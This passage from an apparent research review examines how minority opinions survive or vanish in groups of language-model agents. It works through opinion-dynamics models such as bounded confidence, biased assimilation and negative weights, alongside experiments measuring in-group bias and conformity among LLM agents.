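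Akbar and colleagues tested the smooth part of this prediction with agents whose beliefs follow a fixed formula but who communicate through language models. As the share of committed agents rose from 5% to 40%, the other agents' average belief rose smoothly with all four models. They also prove that this kind of formula can't produce a tipping point, a critical share beyond which the group's opinion suddenly changes. The experiment therefore shows only that writing and reading messages didn't introduce one, not how language models behave when they revise their own opinions.

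Tipping points do appear when language models choose between conventions. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had random pairs of agents each choose one of two letters. Agents earned points for matching, received a penalty for not matching, and remembered only their last few interactions. The researchers started each group with all agents using the same letter, then added committed agents that always used the other one.

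The share of committed agents needed to convert the group ranged from 2% (one agent among 48) to 67% (a majority), depending on the model and on which letter the group already used. Groups starting from scratch settled on some letters more often than others, and groups already using one of these stronger letters were harder to convert. Llama 3.1 70B groups even abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. In theoretical models the threshold is between 10% and 40%, and in an experiment with people it was 25%. The researchers gave groups of most of the language models only 30 rounds to change, so a smaller minority might have won with more time.

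*Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) found a similar asymmetry in a mathematical model of large groups, based on the choices of four open-weight models. When a DeepSeek model chose between words for emotions, a committed group of 3% could replace one word with another, but the reverse change required over 63%. For another pair of words, the thresholds were 21% and 29%. Some changes were impossible however large the committed group was, so a minority that never changes its answer can still lose. These thresholds may not apply to debates, because the games reward agents for matching their partners, whereas agents in a debate are usually asked for the right answer.

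Committed agents had less influence on factual and disputed claims in the simulations in *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026). Dhayalkar measured how eight small models changed their stated probability that a claim was true after reading one peer's estimate, then used those measurements to simulate 10,000 agents over 30 rounds. When 10% of the agents were permanently fixed at 0.95, the final average moved by at most 0.15. If ordinary agents started at 0.5 and moved halfway towards each opinion they read, the same minority would raise them to about 0.85.

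The models' own tendencies probably explain much of the difference. In between 5% and 24% of the measured responses to a clearly different opinion, the model moved away from that opinion, which no set of averaging weights can reproduce. Most models' opinions also drifted up or down depending on the claim.

Committed agents often prevented agreement in these simulations. With Llama 3.1 8B, the share of runs that reached consensus fell from 100% to 0%. Part of this fall may come from Dhayalkar's definition of consensus as a standard deviation below 0.12. If the standard deviation includes the committed agents, a group with 10% of its members fixed at 0.95 can't meet this definition unless the others rise above 0.55, even if the others all agree with each other.

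Agents that start out neutral may be easier to move. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026), a persistently biased minority shifted neutral Llama 3.2 agents faster and further than the Friedkin–Johnsen model predicted. The neutral agents also adopted the minority's way of arguing more than they adopted its position. A judge that reads the arguments might therefore find more support for the minority than a count of the answers would.

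## When groups stay apart for good

If agents keep moving at least slightly towards every outsider they read and disagree with, in-group bias delays agreement but doesn't prevent it. Groups can stay apart for good if agents ignore distant opinions, stop responding to opposing evidence as they become certain, or move away from whatever the out-group believes. Any of these can happen even when every agent reads every other agent.

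### Ignoring distant opinions

Suppose five agents follow the bounded-confidence rule with a radius of 0.3, so each averages only the opinions within 0.3 of its own. Their opinions start at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. After one round, three agents are at 0.1 and two are at 0.85. The groups are now 0.75 apart, so no agent's opinion changes again.

This rule violates the attention condition of the consensus theorem, which requires an agent to give some weight to anyone it reads and disagrees with. The groups stay apart because the weight falls to zero at the radius, not because it falls abruptly. They would still ignore each other if the weight faded smoothly to zero at a distance of 0.3, but they would eventually agree if it dropped to 0.01 instead of zero.

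The minority here keeps disagreeing but loses the vote three to two. It still influences the decision if the group reports its average opinion, which is 0.4 rather than 0.1.

A group can also split when a chain of agents connects everyone at the start. For example, five agents might start with opinions of 0, 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, each close enough to the next to influence it. After one round, their opinions are 0.1, 0.1, 0.225, 0.6 and 0.75. The two agents that started at 0 have pulled the middle agent down, leaving a gap of 0.375 above it, which is too wide for influence to cross. In the next round, the two groups reach about 0.14 and 0.68 and stop changing.

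Splits can take longer to appear. Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation*, note that six agents spaced exactly one radius apart never reach consensus. If they start at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, each is still within 0.2 of the next after four rounds. The two middle agents move more than 0.2 apart in the fifth, and the two groups end at 0.33 and 0.67.

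Once a gap wider than the radius opens between two neighbouring opinions, it can't close. Agents below the gap average only opinions from below it, so the highest of them can't rise, and the lowest agent above the gap can't fall for the same reason. This holds only for neighbours in the order of opinions, although Hegselmann and Krause state it for any two agents. In the earlier example with agents at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the outer two started further apart than the radius and still reached agreement.

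Blondel, Hendrickx and Tsitsiklis (2008), in *On Krause's multi-agent consensus model with state-dependent connectivity (Extended version)*, prove that opinions stop changing after a finite number of rounds, and that any two final opinions are either equal or at least one radius apart. In their simulations, separate final opinions are usually about two radii apart, and evenly spread opinions form more than one cluster only if they span more than about 5.1 radii, which on a scale from 0 to 1 means a radius below about 0.2. This fits the simulations by Hegselmann and Krause, in which 625 random opinions ended as 38 separate opinions with a radius of 0.01, two camps with 0.15, and a consensus with 0.25. The groups above could split with a radius of 0.3 because five agents are too few to spread evenly.

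A minority can even pull the final consensus closer to its own opinion than to the majority's if its radius is smaller. In the earlier example of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, if the three lower agents average all five opinions, they move to 0.4 and then to 0.58, while the other two stay at 0.85. The groups are then only 0.27 apart, close enough for the minority to average all five opinions too, and all the agents agree on 0.69 in the third round.

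### Evidence that counts less when it disagrees

People who read the same inconclusive evidence can come away with more extreme versions of the views they already held. Psychologists call this biased assimilation: people accept evidence that supports their view and scrutinise evidence against it. Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012), in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*, add it to the DeGroot model with the update

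x_i(t+1) = [w_ii x_i + x_i^b s_i] / [w_ii + x_i^b s_i + (1 − x_i)^b (d_i − s_i)].

Here w_ii is the agent's weight on itself, and d_i is its total weight on the agents it reads. The weighted sum of those agents' opinions, s_i, measures their support for yes, and d_i − s_i measures their support for no. The agent multiplies support for yes by x_i^b and support for no by (1 − x_i)^b, where b sets the strength of the bias and b = 0 gives ordinary averaging.

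Suppose an agent at 0.8 reads one agent at 1 and one at 0, and all three weights are 1. With b = 0 it moves to 0.6. With b = 1 it stays at 0.8, because its bias offsets the pull towards the middle. With b = 2 it becomes more extreme, moving to 0.86, even though the evidence it read was balanced.

This rule differs from the weighted averaging in the consensus theorem in two ways. An agent at 0 or 1 gives opposing evidence no weight, so its opinion never changes. An agent's opinion can also move outside the range of the opinions it reads, which weighted averaging does not allow. With b = 1 and no self-weight, two agents at 0.6 that read each other both move to 0.69, as they would if each treated the other's agreement as independent evidence.

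### Why like-minded contacts aren't enough

Dandekar and colleagues asked whether homophily, the tendency to have more contact with similar people, could polarize a group by itself. To measure disagreement, they square the difference between each pair of linked agents' opinions, multiply it by the link's weight, and add up the results. When any two agents give each other the same weight, averaging never raises this total, however similar the agents' contacts are to them.

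They acknowledge that the measure gives a misleadingly low score to two hostile camps with few links between them. But averaging can't make the camps more extreme, because no opinion can move outside the range of starting opinions.

Biased assimilation changes this. Suppose two equally large groups start at mirrored opinions, such as 0.6 and 0.4. Each agent reads h members of its own group for every outsider, with equal weights and no self-weight. If r is the first group's odds of yes, x/(1 − x), then one round changes r to

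r^b (hr + 1)/(h + r).

Near r = 1, this multiplies a small lead by b + (h − 1)/(h + 1). The lead grows if b is above 2/(h + 1) and fades if b is below it. With h = 4 the threshold is 0.4:

| b | Opinions after 5 rounds | Final opinions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.54 and 0.46 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 and 0.35 | 0.87 and 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.97 and 0.03 | 1 and 0 |

The groups agree in the borderline case, b = 2/(h + 1), although the published theorem includes it under lasting disagreement. With h = 3 and b = ½, for example, their only equilibrium between 0 and 1 is at 0.5.

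Homophily can have a stronger effect when agents exchange arguments instead of numbers. *Differentiation without Distancing. Explaining Bi-Polarization of Opinions without Negative Influence* simulated 20 agents that each based their opinion on six arguments and passed arguments to one another. Like-minded agents can give each other new arguments for the same side, so a group can split without anyone disliking or discounting anyone. Language model agents also exchange arguments, so the result for averaging agents may understate how contact with like-minded peers affects language model agents.

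### When a biased minority survives

The outcomes in the table depend on the two groups being exact mirror images. Xia, Ye and colleagues (2019) prove in *Analysis of a Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics Model with Biased Assimilation* that for any positive b on a strongly connected graph, agreement at 0.5 is unstable, while agreement at 0 or 1 is stable. If all agents start at 0.51 with b = 0.25 and no self-weight, they pass 0.9 in round 18. The split at 0.87 and 0.13 is also unstable, because any small shift by both groups in the same direction grows by about 6% a round.

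Whether a group can stay fully divided, with some agents at 0 and the rest at 1, depends mainly on b:

- **Below 1**, a full split is unstable on every strongly connected graph.
- **At exactly 1**, it is stable if every agent reads more agents on its own side than on the other, assuming equal weights.
- **Above 1**, it is stable when everyone reads everyone, as long as each side has at least two agents.

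Stability here means that agents return to the split after a small disturbance. It doesn't mean that every group ends up divided.

Suppose seven agents start at 0.1 and three at 0.9, and all read each other equally with no self-weight. With b = 1, the minority falls to 0.78 after one round and 0.49 after two, so all ten then answer no. With b = 2, the minority rises to 0.97 in the first round and continues towards 1. A strongly biased minority therefore keeps its answer, though it still loses the vote seven to three. A lone dissenter would not keep its answer even with strong bias, unless it was completely certain, because it reads no other agent that supports it.

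The minority can also win if the majority only weakly favors its own answer. If the seven start at 0.45 and the three at 0.95, with b = 2, the seven move to 0.52 after one round. All the agents are then above 0.5, and Xia and colleagues show that in this case they all converge to 1 whenever b is at least 1.

### Moving away from the out-group

An agent that dislikes a group may treat that group's opinion as a reason to believe the opposite. The control theorist Claudio Altafini modelled this in 2013 by allowing negative weights. Opinions run from −1 (no) to 1 (yes), with 0 as neutral, and an agent that gives another a negative weight averages in the opposite of the other's opinion. The absolute values of the weights still sum to 1. Negative weights break the requirement that the bias factor lie between 0 and 1.

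Suppose the agents form two camps, with positive weights inside each camp and negative weights between them. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Exponential Convergence of the Discrete-Time Altafini Model*, show that if the graph is strongly connected and every agent gives some weight to its own opinion, the camps settle at opposite values from almost any start. This happens because reversing the sign of every opinion in one camp turns the rule into ordinary averaging with positive weights. After that reversal, all the opinions converge to some value c, so the original opinions end at c in one camp and −c in the other.

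When two groups oppose each other, one can switch to no even if every agent starts out leaning towards yes. In a group of five, three agents start at 0.1 and two at 0.6, so all five lean towards yes. If they average with equal weights, they agree on 0.3. If the two groups oppose each other, the three settle at −0.18 and the two at 0.18. The minority still answers yes, but its arguments for yes have driven the majority to no, so it loses the vote three to two. If the three had started at 0.2 and the two at 0.1, the minority would have switched to no instead.

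Groups stay apart for good only when there are two camps. Three agents that all oppose each other converge to 0, and so do two agents if one trusts the other but the other opposes it. No agent then has an opinion, so the minority loses both its dissent and its share of the decision.

### Disagreement that appears from nowhere

In *Opinion dynamics and wisdom under out-group discrimination*, Eger (2013) lets agents oppose a group in other ways. Each agent follows its in-group and matches an inverted version of the out-group's opinions, where the inversion can be any function. Eger proves that if out-group links are strong enough, a consensus can last only at an opinion that every agent's inversion leaves unchanged. That opinion is 0 on Altafini's scale, but no such opinion exists when the only answers are yes and no.

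Opposition can break a consensus that already exists. Suppose ten agents, in teams of three and seven, all answer no. Each agent then inverts the other team's answers and adopts the answer with the most support. Each agent in the team of three counts seven inverted answers for yes and at most three for no, so all three switch to yes. The team of seven stays with no, and the two teams disagree permanently.

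Nettasinghe, Percus and Lerman (2025), in *How out-group animosity can shape partisan divisions*, use separate numbers for liking the in-group (α) and disliking the out-group (β). In the large population they analyse, everyone sees everyone, agents switch at the slightest net pressure, and a choice starts out equally popular in both groups. With groups of 70% and 30%, members of the smaller group feel a pull of 0.3α towards the popular choice and a push of 0.7β away from it. If β is less than 3/7 of α, everyone adopts the popular choice. If β is between 3/7 and 7/3 of α, the larger group adopts the popular choice and the smaller group the other one. The smaller group can therefore end up with a different choice even if its members like each other twice as much as they dislike outsiders.

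Dissent of this kind carries no information about the question. The smaller group would have rejected whichever choice happened to be popular.

### Disliking compared with discounting

An agent that discounts a group moves its answer less towards the group's answers, while an agent that dislikes a group moves its answer away from them. This difference matters most for accuracy.

*Group Identity, Social Learning and Opinion Dynamics* (Della Lena and Merlino, 2022) models agents who also read an unbiased source that reveals the truth, which is 1 in the paper's examples. In one example, a lone agent faces a group of three, and each agent gives a weight of 1/5 to itself, to each of the others and to the source. If everyone dislikes the other group, the three settle at 3/5 and the lone agent at −1/5. If each agent instead ignored the other group and added that weight to its own, all four would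 reach 1.

Better information in the minority can make the majority less accurate, because the majority moves away from whatever the minority believes. When the lone agent raises its weight on the source from 1/5 to 1/2, its opinion improves from −1/5 to 5/11, but the majority's falls from 3/5 to 3/11.

These numbers depend on where the scale's neutral point is. If the truth were 0, everyone would still find it, because the opposite of 0 is 0. The example therefore shows how much damage dislike can do when the right answer is at one end of the scale, as it is for a yes-or-no question.

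The remedies differ as well. More contact between the groups helps agents that discount each other agree sooner, but Nettasinghe and colleagues find that it makes a split more likely when agents dislike each other. Suppose β is half of α in the population split 70 to 30. The smaller group breaks away if agents see equal fractions of both groups, but everyone agrees if they see 60% of their own group and 40% of the other.

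It isn't clear how often people behave this way. Eger cites a laboratory experiment by Takács, Flache and Mäs that found no strong evidence that people distance themselves from the opinions of someone they dislike. But that experiment deliberately left out group identity, which drives opposition in these models.

### Permanent and temporary disagreement

Giving the other group a small positive weight and giving it zero weight lead to opposite outcomes in the long run, but the two may be hard to tell apart in a short debate. The table uses the groups that froze under bounded confidence, with three agents at 0.1 and two at 0.85. Each agent gives the other group a fixed total weight and the rest to its own group. In the last row, agents give a weight of 0.01 to the opposite of the other group's opinion.

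| Weight on the other group | Gap after 5 rounds | First round in which all answer no |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.246 | 13 |
| 0.01 | 0.678 | 135 |
| 0.001 | 0.743 | 1,353 |
| 0 | 0.750 | Never |
| −0.01 | 0.750 | Never |

With a weight of 0.001, five rounds remove only 1% of the gap. Even with a weight of 0.01, each group moves by 0.036. That is less than a quarter of a step on the seven-point scale that Yazici and colleagues used to score messages, so they probably wouldn't detect it.

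Groups can stay apart in practice because they converge too slowly. In *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion fragmentation and polarization*, simulated people follow a bounded-confidence rule on a platform that favours contact between the like-minded. Some of the populations would eventually form a single cluster, but so slowly that "in practice consensus will never appear".

A single agent can end a disagreement that would otherwise be permanent. Suppose the radius is 0.5 and two camps of ten agents each start at 0.05 and 0.95. On their own, the camps never move. If one more agent starts at 0.5, it is within the radius of both camps and draws them inwards until they are within the radius of each other, and all 21 agents agree in round 8. With camps of fifty, they agree in round 31. Blondel and colleagues use a similar example to show that there is no limit to how long agreement can take as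 the camps grow.

We also can't tell why groups stay apart just from the fact that they do. Groups can keep influencing each other and still stay apart if each agent is pulled towards its own starting opinion. And seeing language model agents resist out-group messages for a few rounds isn't enough to tell whether they would resist forever.

A better test is to repeat a single round many times from the same starting point, changing only what the outsiders believe. The weight is positive if the readers' average opinion moves in the same direction as the outsiders', and negative if it moves in the opposite direction. A weight of 0.01 shifts a reader's opinion by only 0.01 when the outsiders' opinion changes from 0 to 1. If replies vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, a researcher needs about 800 runs at each of those two values for that shift to reach two standard errors. Enough runs can show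 that a weight is too small to matter in a debate of a given length, but no number of runs can prove that it is exactly zero.

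## In-group bias measured in language model agents

Language models favour their own group when they read other agents' answers, even if its members share only a colour. The strength of this bias varies a lot. A wrong answer from outsiders had about a quarter of the effect of the same answer from the model's own group in one experiment, and 71–97% in another. Both experiments recorded only one reply after the model read its peers' answers, so neither shows how the bias affects a minority answer over several rounds.

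### Seven peers with the same wrong answer

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. People went along with the actors on about 32% of these trials. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) ran a version of this experiment on 12 open-weight language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Their nine tasks included a text version of the line test, science questions and logic puzzles.

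Each model first answered a question alone. If it was right, it received the question again in a fresh prompt, along with the answers of seven scripted peers, who all picked the same wrong option and gave only its letter, without reasons. The conformity rate is the share of these second trials in which the model switched to the peers' option.

The researchers formed groups in three ways. In the first, they told the model in its prompt that it belonged to Group Blue and labelled each peer as Blue or Green. In the second, the groups were AI systems and humans, and in the third, they were the model's own family and GPT models. Without any labels, the conformity rate was 13.3%.

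| Groups | All seven peers from the model's group | All seven peers from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI and human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Own model family and GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% |

The rates for human peers and for peers from the model's own family don't differ significantly from 13.3%. The others do.

On average, labelling the peers as outsiders lowered conformity by 5.6 points, while labelling them as the model's own group raised it by 3.5. So most of the bias comes from giving outsiders' answers less weight, as in the generalized-bias model. In a similar 1990 experiment with people, the own-group effect was slightly larger. Conformity rose from 32% to 58% when the wrong answer came from a person's own group, and fell to 8% when it came from another group.

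The colours produced the largest discount, even though they carry no information. Human outsiders were hardly discounted. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training may teach models to defer to people, or that models may treat unlabelled participants as human anyway.

The paper calls the drop for outsiders "divergence", but the experiment can't show whether models discount outsiders or move away from them. Every scored trial began with the model holding the right answer, and it would keep that answer whether it ignored the outsiders' wrong answer or moved away from it.

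### A correct answer from the other group

In Asch's experiments, a single actor who gave the right answer cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. In the language models, however, average conformity went from 13.3% to 14.1% when one of seven unlabelled peers gave the right answer, a difference that could be due to chance.

With labels, the effect of this correct ally depended on which group it came from:

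| Who gives the wrong answer | No ally | Ally from the model's group | Ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| The other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

An ally from the same group as the majority made little difference. Surprisingly, models gave up a correct answer most often (21.4% of the time) when six members of their own group were wrong and one outsider was right, even though one fewer peer backed the wrong answer than when all seven were wrong. Averaging with positive weights cannot produce this, because replacing a wrong answer with a right one can only move the average towards the right one.

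The model may treat an outsider's support as a reason to doubt its own answer, which amounts to giving the outsider's answer a negative weight. Alternatively, the mixed list may make the groups more conspicuous, so that six Blue peers on one answer and one Green peer on the other look like a disagreement between groups. Labels may not be the whole cause, because five of the 12 models, all with 14 billion parameters or fewer, also conformed more when the ally had no label. The largest rise was 9.6 points, for Qwen2.5-7B.

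Either way, a correct minority answer is more likely to be lost if its only other supporter is an outsider. The effect was even stronger when Soffer and colleagues replaced the group labels with claims that some participants had passed a safety audit or had safety training. Conformity rose to 23.5% when the wrong majority had this credential, and to 35.8% when the one correct peer lacked it. The credential was only a line in the prompt, which the model could not verify.

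### Reasoning before answering

In all these trials, Soffer and colleagues prompted the models to reply with a letter and no explanation. They then repeated the experiment with an instruction to reason in writing first. Conformity to unlabelled peers fell from 13.3% to 6.7%. It was 8.1% with peers from the model's own group and 5.6% with outsiders, and neither figure differs significantly from 6.7%.

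The gap between the two groups thus shrank from 9.1 points to 2.5, and with colours from 12.2 points to 3.2 (8.0% against 4.8%). Both smaller gaps were still significant. The outsider ally no longer did any harm on average. When the majority were outsiders, an ally from the model's own group still helped, lowering conformity to 3.9%.

Models conformed less to everyone when they reasoned, which would be expected to shrink the gap between the effects of their own group and of outsiders. The effect of outsiders with a different colour also rose relative to that of the model's own group, from 26% without reasoning to 60% with it.

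These models are small or middling by current standards, and today's leading models normally reason before they answer, so the figures without reasoning probably overstate the bias in a debate between current models. They may be more accurate for systems that use small models with short replies to save money. Each model also tended to conform most on the tasks that were hardest for the other models.

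### Similar personas and the same wrong answer

Groups in real systems are often defined by personas rather than colours. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a one-sentence persona and wrote six variants of it, from "almost same" to "completely unrelated". The three closest variants were the in-group and the other three were the out-group. The agents ran on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 or Qwen3-8B and answered multiple-choice questions without explaining their answers.

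One test isolates the effect of a peer's identity by showing the agent a single peer's wrong answer and changing only the peer's persona. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions from many subjects, the wrong answer raised GPT-4o's error rate by 20.1 points when it came from a similar persona and by 14.2 when it came from a dissimilar one. Across three models and six question sets, the increase from a dissimilar peer was between 71% and 97% of the increase from a similar one. The discount for a dissimilar persona is much smaller than the one for colours.

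(Lei and colleagues also report how often agents gave the peer's wrong answer, which was 38.3% and 30.8% in the GPT-4o example. Those rates are higher than the rise in errors, so they must include questions that the agent would have got wrong anyway. The rise in errors is the better measure of influence.)

The bias looks much larger when two peers contradict each other. In the test of truth against loyalty, the agent reads one similar and one dissimilar peer, and the researchers vary which of them is right. This is the accuracy on MMLU-Pro when the two peers' personas are as far apart as possible:

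| Model | Both peers wrong | Only the dissimilar peer right | Only the similar peer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.8% | 58.0% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.5% | 60.2% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.1% | 49.8% | 86.1% |

In the test with one peer, a dissimilar peer influenced GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 when nobody contradicted that peer. Lei and colleagues conclude that the models largely ignore correct answers from dissimilar peers, but it seems more likely that the models use similarity to choose between peers who disagree. When the two peers' personas were about equally similar to its own, GPT-4o scored 71.9% if the less similar peer was right and 72.9% if the more similar one was.

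In a further test with four peers, GPT-4o followed wrong answers from similar personas more than those from dissimilar ones, even when the similar peers were outnumbered three to one. A minority answer, whether right or wrong, could therefore benefit if the agents that share it resemble the agent reading it.

Personas, unlike colours, can confound similarity with expertise. In the researchers' sample prompt, the agent is a software engineer, the similar peer is a data scientist who stresses analytical thinking, and the dissimilar peer is an artist who prefers intuition. Trusting the data scientist more on a technical question could be sensible. The bias was also strongest in the subjects where GPT-4o was least accurate (a correlation of −0.70 across 57 subjects). Part of this correlation probably arises because a model that is nearly always right seldom adopts either peer's wrong answer.

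Hiding the peers' personas brought the bias close to zero. Of three prompts meant to reduce the bias, the most effective was the simplest, an instruction to judge answers by whether they were correct and not by who gave them.

### Personas of the same gender or race

In *From Single to Societal*, Li, Liu and Feng (2026) gave agents personas with a gender or a race and had them discuss graduate-level science questions or try to persuade each other about social and political claims. They wrote the agents' opening statements in advance and swapped only the personas, so any change in the result must come from the personas. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.

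Pairs of agents with the same persona agreed more often after one exchange, but mainly in the persuasion task. In that task, the rate at which an agent adopted the other's position was 3 to 12 points higher in same-persona pairs than across all pairs. On the science questions, the difference ranged from −2.5 to 5.7 points.

These comparisons understate the bias, because "all pairs" includes the same-persona pairs. The largest difference was for Gemini with race personas, at 46.0% for same-race pairs and 33.7% for all pairs. There were four race personas, so a quarter of the possible pairs match a persona with itself. If every combination counts equally, the rate for pairs of different races must have been about 29.6%, or 64% of the same-race rate.

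Some personas were also more persuasive than others, regardless of who was listening. After five rounds with DeepSeek-V3, Black personas persuaded White personas 24 percentage points more often than White personas persuaded Black ones, up from 20 points after the first round. Such a difference can change the final answer, as one-sided in-group bias can.

In the science discussions, Li and colleagues split each group evenly between two personas. Agents with one persona started with the right answer, and agents with the other all started with the same wrong answer. After up to five rounds, groups were on average 8% more likely to settle on the women's answer than on the men's. With GPT-4o, accuracy was 10% higher when the Black personas started with the right answer than when the White personas did. So a persona's label can change which answer a group settles on, although neither answer started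 out in the minority here.

### Why a conformity rate isn't an averaging weight

These rates can't be used directly as weights in the influence matrix. A rate of 16.4% would mean that a model gives its peers a weight of 0.164 only if models copied their peers at random. An averaging agent changes its printed answer only when its opinion crosses a cut-off.

Suppose a model is 90% confident in the correct one of two options, and its peers are certain of the other. If it gives its peers a total weight of 0.4, its confidence falls to 54% and it keeps its answer, but at a weight of 0.5 its confidence falls to 45% and it switches. The conformity rate therefore depends on how many questions the model was initially unsure about.

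The ratio between the two groups' weights also depends on how the model's confidence is distributed. If it is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, conformity rates of 16.4% and 4.2% correspond to weights of 0.14 for the in-group and 0.04 for outsiders, so outsiders have 29% of the in-group's weight. If the number of questions instead rises steadily from zero at a confidence of 0.5 to its maximum at 1, the same rates correspond to weights of 0.29 and 0.17, and outsiders have 59% of the in-group's weight.

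Also unlike in a debate, the models didn't see their own earlier answers when they read their peers' answers, so the experiment provides little evidence of how much weight they give their own. It recorded only changes from a right answer to a wrong one.

The models' conformity was also not proportional to the number of peers who gave the wrong answer. For the two smallest models, it was 27.8% when all seven unlabelled peers were wrong, and 29.2%, 25.2%, 15.2% and 3.5% when one, two, three and four of them switched to the right answer. It fell to 3.5% only when the wrong answer lost its majority among the peers, which looks more like following the majority than averaging.

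### An illustration with the measured rates

The two-group formula can illustrate what a discount of this size would do if it were an averaging weight, though the result is not a prediction for any real system. The example has seven agents that start with no and three that start with yes, with colour labels that match their answers. The out-group discount is the ratio of the two conformity rates, which is 4.2/16.4, or about 0.26, without reasoning and 4.8/8.0, or 0.60, with it.

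| Discount | Where the freed weight goes | Minority's final share | Rounds to halve the disagreement | First round in which all answer no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | To the agent's own team | 0.30 | 2.3 | 5 |
| 0.26 | All weights rescaled | 0.21 | 1.1 | 2 |
| 0.60 | To the agent's own team | 0.30 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 0.60 | All weights rescaled | 0.26 | 0.4 | 1 |

The minority loses in every row. In-group bias preserves its answer until the fifth round at most, which is longer than many debates last.

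The table assumes that both teams discount each other equally. This is reasonable when the teams are named after colours, because swapping Blue and Green changed Soffer and colleagues' results by less than 1%. The assumption is less safe when the teams run on different models, because one team may be more biased than the other, and a minority can win if it is the more biased side.

### Who reads whom

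Two groups can also keep different answers without in-group bias, because their members rarely read each other's. An agent with a single link to an outsider may give that outsider's answer as much weight as anyone else's. In the influence matrix, a missing link is a weight of zero, whereas in-group bias reduces the weights on existing links to outsiders.

Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, had 100 agents discuss whether a ship is still the same ship once its crew has replaced every part. In two versions, the majority initially strongly disagreed that it is, and a minority of 10% or 30% strongly agreed. A third version split the agents evenly. The researchers varied how often agents had links to agents with the same starting opinion, from never to always. They left out in-group bias, and nothing in the prompts assigned the agents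 to groups.

The fate of a 10% minority depended on both the network and the model:

- With Llama 3.2 3B, most of the population moved to the minority's side when every link joined agents with opposite opinions. In the more mixed networks, opinions stayed mostly on the majority's side.
- With Gemma 3 4B, the split stayed at roughly 90 to 10 in every network.
- When agents also learned how opinions were distributed among their neighbours, the minority's side won with Llama in every network that had links between the groups by design. With Gemma it won only when all links ran between the groups.

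A minority of ten can have this much influence because of its position in the network. If every link joins a member of one group to a member of the other, both groups have the same total number of links, whatever their sizes. If agents gave all neighbours equal weight when averaging, the ten would then have half of the total influence. That alone would lead to a neutral consensus, so the rest of the shift probably comes from Llama's own leaning, which also moved evenly split groups towards agreement.

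Cau and colleagues used only one network for each level of mixing, which limits what their experiment shows. The experiment is also limited because the software moved an agent's opinion one step away from the speaker's whenever the agent rejected an argument, so any movement apart came partly from this rule.

In an older experiment, Chuang and colleagues added a bias based on opinions rather than groups (*Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, 2024). Their networks of agents tended to reach a consensus in line with the scientific evidence, but fragmented when the prompts induced confirmation bias. Without such prompts, agents seem to favour like-minded neighbours only weakly, since giving those neighbours extra weight barely improved the predictions of Probine and colleagues.

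### Artificial classes over many rounds

It is easier to follow a biased group over thousands of interactions when the agents are simpler. In *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 agents that were linear classifiers rather than language models. Each agent is a list of 30 numbers that turns a question into a yes or a no, along with a running estimate of how much it trusts every other agent.

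When an agent hears an opinion, it moves its own opinion towards that one if it trusts the speaker and away from it if it doesn't. It then trusts the speaker more if they agreed and less if they disagreed. Every agent also has a meaningless class label, A or B. Biased agents treat a message from their own class as if they agreed with it more than they do, and a message from the other class as if they agreed with it less.

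Even without bias, the agents split into two hostile camps unrelated to their labels, because distrust reverses a speaker's influence. When enough agents were biased, the camps matched the two classes. When only half of the agents were strongly biased, trust followed the labels but opinions didn't, even after a million interactions per pair of agents. The unbiased half maintained a division of opinion that cut across the classes.

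Caticha and colleagues tested one language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, but only on single updates and without class labels. In one test, it read records about an invented place and then the conclusion of an analyst with a known track record. Its opinion moved in the direction predicted by the formula in 94.7% of 550 cases, including away from analysts who were usually wrong. Moving away is reasonable when a question has two possible answers, because if someone who is nearly always wrong picks one, the other is probably right. This result isn't evidence that language models would move away from an agent because of its label.

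### Labels and repeated revision together

It is also unclear whether language model agents become more biased as they interact. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups handed out points over ten rounds. The labels alone led them to favour their own group by 6 to 9 points, and ten rounds of shared history added almost nothing. In other versions of the experiment, the effect of shared history grew with the number of rounds and then levelled off. These results may not apply to judging answers, which is a different task from dividing up points.

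*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studies a setting closer to a debate. Groups of 9 or 12 agents answered graduate-level questions while exchanging messages over several rounds and trying to elect a leader. Unlabelled groups formed no factions, but groups with visible labels did, even when the labels were neutral colours. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the factions matched the displayed labels and only very weakly matched the agents' real model families.

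Truthful labels also made the groups slower and less accurate. Labelled groups of nine took 31% more rounds and gave 9% fewer correct answers than unlabelled ones. For groups of twelve, the figures were 15% and 11%. These totals don't show what happened to minority answers, because a labelled group could do worse either when a correct minority failed to persuade the other faction or when a wrong minority kept its answer for longer.

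A direct test would need group labels, repeated revision and a minority answer tracked from round to round. The other experiments each have only some of these. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert followed a 20% minority through repeated revision, but without labels. Li and colleagues used labels and several rounds, but the groups in their science discussions started evenly split. Soffer and colleagues had a labelled model hold a correct answer against a majority, but for only one reply.

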